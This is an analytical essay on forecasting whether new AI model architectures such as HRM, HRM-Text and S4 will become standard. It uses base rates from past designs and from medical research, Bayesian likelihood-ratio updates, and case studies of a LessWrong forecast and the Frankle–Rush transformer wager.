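Medical researchers have carried out the kind of study that AI lacks. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, found 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 in six major basic-science journals that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then checked what had become of each by October 2002. A randomised trial assigns people to a treatment or a comparison group by chance:

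| Stage | Findings | Share of the 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Article with a clear medical promise | 101 | 100% |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% |
| Extensively used for the licensed purpose | 1 | 1% |

By the rule of succession, one success in 101 medical findings gives an estimate of about 2%, with an interval of 0.2% to 5%. This is far below the 20% from the eight architectures, even though the medical findings had about 20 years to succeed. One likely reason is that the medical sample includes the kind of failure that people forget.

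Of the 101 findings, 74 never had a published randomised trial, and some of those might have worked. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* cites a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human tests had reduced brain damage in animals about as much as those that did not, so the early results don't seem to have guided the choice of which to test in people. Small architectures can also disappear without a large-scale test, so the share that lasts is lower than the share that could have worked.

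Success in medicine can also take decades. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* reports that, among findings that did reach patients, the median time from the original discovery to the first highly cited human study was 24 years. A five-year limit would make little sense in medicine, but developers can test a new architecture within days or weeks.

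The analogy with medicine fails in other ways too. A new treatment must be shown to be safe and effective before doctors can use it widely, while an AI company can adopt a new design whenever it likes, which should make success more common in AI. But medicine has room for thousands of treatments because there are thousands of diseases, whereas most leading language models share one basic architecture. A new design that competes directly with that architecture has far fewer chances to be adopted.

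Company involvement may also matter differently in AI than in medicine. In the medical study, having an author from industry sped up progress to human trials about eightfold, with a 95% interval of 3 to 19. Of the three architectures that lasted or partly lasted, the LSTM and S4 came from academic researchers and Memory Networks came from Facebook. The DNC and the Relation Network came from DeepMind, and both faded. Eight cases are too few to show that company backing makes no difference, but they give no reason to raise the estimate for a new design just because a company built it.

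## How far should a single release move a forecast?

When developers announce a record score for a new design, the estimated chance that the design will last should usually rise by only a few percentage points. Later tests deserve more weight, especially a comparison with a well-tuned standard model and a test of larger versions of the design.

### The calculation

The arithmetic is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't:

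odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the design will last than if it won't. Suppose 60% of lasting designs first appear with a record score, compared with 40% of the others. The ratio for a record score is then 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

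The past cases support a prior of about 10%, though 5% and 20% are also defensible. The table follows one imaginary release from each of these three priors. All the ratios in it are assumptions, because nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | Assumed ratio | From 5% | From 10% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developers report a record | 1.5 | 7% | 14% | 27% |
| The organisers confirm it on hidden tasks | 1.5 | 11% | 20% | 36% |
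| Then either a matched baseline nearly equals it | 0.3 | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Or the advantage holds at two larger sizes | 5 | 37% | 56% | 74% |

Only one of the last two rows applies, and each updates the odds from the second row. For example, if the starting probability is 20%, the odds after the hidden test are 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 0.56, a probability of 36%. If the advantage then holds at larger sizes, the odds rise to 2.81 and the probability to 74%.

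A record score should move a forecast only a little, because designs that faded also had impressive first scores. Confirming the score on hidden tasks rules out leaked answers and overfitting to the public tasks as explanations, but few past designs failed for those reasons.

A disappointing result against a matched baseline gets 0.3 rather than a value near zero because retests can be wrong and developers may adopt a design for its speed or stability. Attention Residuals did badly in a retest but is now part of Kimi K3.

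The ratio of 5 matters most and is also the least certain. A forecaster who started at 5% would end at 26% with a ratio of 3 and at 54% with a ratio of 10. A much higher ratio would be hard to justify, because Primer's advantage grew with compute in its developers' own tests, yet the complete design never became standard.

HRM followed the downward path in August 2025, when ARC Prize published the hidden-task score and the matched baseline together. The three ratios multiply to 0.675, so a forecaster using them would have ended up slightly more pessimistic about HRM than before its release. HRM-Text later reported a gain over transformers at a billion parameters with equal compute. Sapient was testing its own design, so a ratio of 1.5 seems fair for that result. This would return the estimate almost exactly to its starting point, whether that was 5% or 20%.

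### Counting the same evidence twice

Ratios can be multiplied only if each one takes account of what the forecaster already knows:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for A × ratio for B, given A

A model that solves 40% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks will probably solve many of the hidden ones too, whether or not its design becomes a lasting advance. The hidden score therefore adds little information to the public one. Its likelihood ratio should reflect only what is new, which is confirmation that the public score was not an artefact.

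HRM's original paper reported good results on four benchmarks, but together they may deserve little more weight than a single record. All four benchmarks consist of small grid puzzles, and the fact that HRM's training procedure suits such puzzles could explain all the scores. Treating the results as four independent records with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds by about 5, as much as a successful test at two larger sizes. That would move a forecaster from 5% to 21%, or from 20% to 56%. News articles and reruns of the released model add even less than the extra benchmarks do.

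A forecaster can also count the same surprise twice. The base rate comes from designs that had already produced a surprising score, so it already accounts for an ordinary surprise. The table's first row applies only if a record stands out even among those designs. Without that row, a successful test at larger sizes would raise the estimate to 28% or 65% instead of 37% or 74%.

### The evidence worth waiting for

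This ranking orders evidence by how much it should move a forecast, from most to least. The times are rough estimates based on past cases.

| Evidence | Who can produce it | Time after release |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model uses the design, and its developer reports what the design adds | Companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Nvidia | One to four years |
| The lead holds at several larger sizes with equal compute | Companies, Ai2, well-funded university groups | Three months to a year |
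| The design beats a tuned, matched baseline at its original size | University groups, ARC Prize | One to three months |
| The unchanged design does well on a new kind of task | Anyone with the code and a few processors | Weeks |
| The score holds on hidden tasks | The benchmark's organisers | Days to weeks |
| The score holds over several training runs | The original team, or anyone with the code | Days to weeks |

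Adoption by a leading model is almost the outcome being forecast, so it usually comes too late to improve the forecast. S4 appeared in 2021, but AI21's Jamba, an early large open model with related layers, came out only in March 2024. Outsiders can at least follow adoption in open models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* had documented the designs of 102 models by September 2026.

Testing a design at several sizes gives the best evidence that arrives early enough to act on, and researchers are getting better at it. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) fits a single formula relating a model's loss to its size, its training data, the number of loops and the share of its experts active at a time. Earlier formulas covered either looping or the share of active experts, but not their joint effect. With such a formula, a forecaster can see whether a design's lead grows or shrinks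 as models get larger, before anyone pays to train a very large one.

It also helps to have a matched pair of models that outsiders can examine. Ai2 has released a 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, and a counterpart called Olmo Hybrid that mixes attention with recurrence. Li and Merrill (2026) compared how well the two predicted the same words after the same text. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) explains that this comparison is necessary because hybrids can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks, but the overall scores reveal little about what hybrids are better at.

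Reuse by another team is often weaker evidence than it seems. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a model for images and text whose language part comes from HRM-Text's open code and data. The paper treats the hierarchical design as a foundation and leaves comparisons with an ordinary model or a simpler recurrent one to separate training runs. It therefore shows that others can build on the design, but not that the design beats the alternatives.

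### A forecast that moved too far

In the summer of 2025, the pseudonymous author testingthewaters published *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The post is a good test case because it includes a probability and a deadline.

The author started by contrasting language models, which train on examples in random order and then stop, with people, who learn continuously from one experience after another. The author saw HRM, CompressARC and two other lines of work as steps towards human-like learning because they all extract more from each example than a single training update does. The human brain showed that very efficient learning was possible, since it runs on about as much energy as a light bulb.

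The author gave a probability of about 75% that a model meeting four conditions would come out before 1 February 2026:

- It would not adapt or imitate a larger pretrained transformer.
- It would continue or draw on this line of research.
- Its language ability would at least equal GPT-4's.
- It would have a tenth to a hundredth of GPT-4's parameters, or fewer.

The author also thought that the model would probably come from a small company such as Sapient, and that further work would lead to AI with most of the abilities people associate with general intelligence.

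When a reader asked why HRM should scale when most things don't, the author pointed to its efficiency. By the author's estimate, HRM used its parameters 3,700 times as efficiently as o3-mini-high, so even a much smaller advantage at scale would amount to a new paradigm. (OpenAI has not published o3-mini-high's size.)

Several replies pointed out the weakness in this comparison. One reader noted that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, had perhaps 23 million parameters and an ordinary image-network design. A small network can be superb at Go, so a small network that solves ARC puzzles is little evidence of unusual efficiency. Another reader argued that HRM's developers would have published language results if they could have got them easily. A third asked for the base rate at which promising new architectures scale up and generalise to new tasks.

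One other reader gave the forecast a 10% chance. Another gave about a 1% chance to a harder outcome, a new architecture surpassing transformers within two years. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, a market on a similar question stood at 12% and later at 9%.

A forecaster who starts at 10% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 27 to justify 75%, compared with the 1.5 assumed above for a self-reported record. Even 10% is generous, since none of the past designs became standard within five years, let alone six months.

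After ARC Prize's tests of HRM and the release of GPT-5, the author considered the predictions less likely to come true, but still thought the line of research could prove useful in unexpected ways.

No model that met the four conditions seems to have appeared by the deadline. (A January 2026 review, *2025 in AI predictions*, marked the forecast false a month too early, and its author corrected this after testingthewaters objected.) The closest candidate is HRM-Text, which came out in May 2026. These are its scores beside those in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023):

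| Test | HRM-Text | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 60.7 | 86.4 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) | 81.9 | 96.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 63.4 | 95.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 72.4 | 87.5 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 84.5 | 92.0 |

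HRM-Text beats GPT-4 on one test of six. Manifold's *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* (2025) required wins on at least half, so the model would have failed even if it had been on time. Its one win, on DROP, is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data, and one of their two checks on DROP found a significant effect. On the clean questions alone, HRM-Text scored 81.1, practically level with GPT-4's overall score.

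The forecast was partly right. Sapient adapted HRM to language within a year, and HRM-Text has only a billion parameters, while GPT-4 is rumoured to have 1.8 trillion. But HRM-Text doesn't learn continuously, and it can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, whereas the forecaster envisioned a model with effectively no limit.

One failed forecast doesn't prove that its author was badly calibrated, because a well-calibrated forecaster's 75% predictions fail one time in four. The market put the chance of success at 12%, which made failure 88% likely, compared with 25% under the author's forecast. The failure therefore favours the market's forecast over the author's by about 3.5 to 1.

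### The Frankle and Rush wager

A second forecast covers the whole field instead of one design. Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that transformers would still be ahead on 1 January 2027. Under the terms quoted in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" on "most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing.

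Rush explained his side in *Podcast episode* (2022), an interview for the podcast of the Stanford course CS224U. S4 had impressed him, and he wanted to believe that a researcher with a small budget could still invent something radically new. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that nothing important about their core had changed.

Even so, he told the interviewer in October 2022, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Companies that train very large models have to plan years ahead, he said, so they avoid risky changes. He also expected chipmakers to build for transformers, which would make other designs harder to explore.

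With less than four weeks left, Rush looks very likely to lose the wager, as he predicted. All the top open models that Tan and colleagues examined keep some form of attention, and no developer of a leading commercial model has announced abandoning it. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), the estimated chance that transformers will still lead on most language benchmarks when the wager ends rose from 90% with 16 forecasters to 98% with 19. Manifold's market on the wager stood at 64% at one point.

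Most of the remaining doubt is about the meaning of "Transformer-like", which the proposition doesn't define, perhaps because the bet began casually. MLSys' *Do we need Attention?*, the abstract of a talk about alternatives to attention, calls the bet an "off-hand wager". Traders on Manifold asked whether mixture-of-experts models count, and one of them passed on Rush's answer that a model is a transformer as long as its experts are. Rush was less sure about diffusion models built from transformer blocks, and said he would have to discuss them with Frankle.

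Mixed designs, which the traders also asked about, are the hardest to classify. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has a stricter definition, under which a model qualifies if it 
combines information from different words mainly through attention layers. Linear attention counts, so Kimi K3 is a transformer, because even its recurrent layers are a form of linear attention. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 probably doesn't qualify, since it has Mamba-2 layers and only a few attention layers. But Mamba-2 is a state-space model, and these are mathematically very close to linear attention, so the rule separates two designs that do nearly the same thing.

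Manifold's market *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* uses a different standard. It counts a major fusion of a transformer with other components as a new architecture, provided the model is generally on par with transformers and much better in some important way. A strong hybrid model could therefore win the bet for Frankle and also count as an architectural breakthrough in this market. The market's price was 46% when only three people had traded, and traders were later buying at 22%.

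The wager is a poor guide to whether a single design will last. *LLMs are complicated now* (Barber, 2026) compares Llama 3, a stack of identical transformer layers, with Nemotron 3 Ultra, which belongs to a generation with many kinds of attention and far more routing between parts. Both generations use attention, so both fit the proposition despite the large changes between them. Rush will probably lose the bet even though S4, the design that inspired his side of it, has partly lasted.

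### Should the update be larger?

The best argument for a larger update is that designs now spread much faster than they did in the 2010s, when most of the past cases appeared. TRM followed HRM by four months. About three months after HRM-Text was released, another team used its architecture to build *Mimir* (2026), a language model with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Training HRM-Text cost little, so many groups can afford to try such a design, and a good one is less likely to take 15 years to spread, as the LSTM did.

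But cheap experiments also expose bad designs sooner, so faster testing should shorten the time it takes to learn whether a design works more than it raises the share of designs that succeed. Faster testing still justifies a somewhat higher estimate for success within five years, since none of the past designs succeeded that quickly.

There are two other reasons to pay attention to a design, though neither makes it more likely to last. The first is that a rare success may be very large, as with the transformer. The second is that recurrent models may be harder to supervise. People can read a language model's chain of thought, though it may not show everything the model computes, whereas a looped model can do more of its computation in internal states. Wang and colleagues moved in this direction with HRM-Text by deleting the long reasoning passages from its training data so that it would rely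 on internal computation.

One reason for a smaller update is that most past designs with surprising scores faded. People usually hear about a new design only because its score is unusually good, so the designs they hear about are partly selected by luck. One commenter on the LessWrong post described developing "cognitive immunity" after years of excitement over new architectures, and warned about papers that spend most of their length on vague inspirations.

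General models also keep overtaking specialized ones, as happened on ARC-AGI-2. A new design's lead over today's models may be gone before anyone has scaled it up, so it has to beat the standard models that will exist by then.

Another reply distinguished state-space models, which at best do a transformer's job more efficiently, from designs like HRM, whose new ideas make a sudden jump in ability at least conceivable. So far, developers have mostly adopted the first kind. That record gives no reason to assign a higher probability to a sudden jump, even though the possibility attracts attention.

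On balance, the case for a smaller update to the probability is stronger. The assumed ratio of 1.5 for a self-reported record is probably too high for most releases.

### Deciding to investigate

A low probability can still justify a test. The decision depends on what the test costs and what its result would change:

expected benefit = chance the design works × chance the test detects it × value if it works

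Suppose, in an invented example, that a company is planning a $10 million training run. A new design has a 3% chance of cutting the cost by a fifth, or $2 million, and a $20,000 test would detect a real saving half the time. The expected benefit is 0.03 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $30,000, so the test is worth running even though it will almost certainly find nothing. At a 1% chance, the expected benefit falls to $10,000 and the test isn't worth its cost. (The example ignores the cost of acting on a false positive.)

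Safety researchers face a similar choice, but they are trying to avoid harm rather than save money. The LessWrong author wanted some of them to study how to align models that keep learning, and to ask the companies building such models about their safety plans. Those proposals made sense even at a probability below 75%. The creator of the Manifold market on HRM also argued, when the price was around 10%, that if such a model could reasonably appear, researchers should start investigating its properties as soon as they can.

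Publicity could also do harm. One reader argued that people who expect an architecture to be much more efficient shouldn't say so in public, because doing so could speed up the development of dangerous systems. The author replied that all the work was already well known, which was true of HRM.

A team can limit costs by investigating in stages. It can rerun the released code first, build a matched baseline only if the score holds, and pay for larger models only if the design still beats that baseline. But it might stop too early, as it would have with chain-of-thought prompting, which helped only large models. A company that can afford it should occasionally test a design at scale even after a disappointing small result, particularly if it has good reason to expect the benefit to grow with size.
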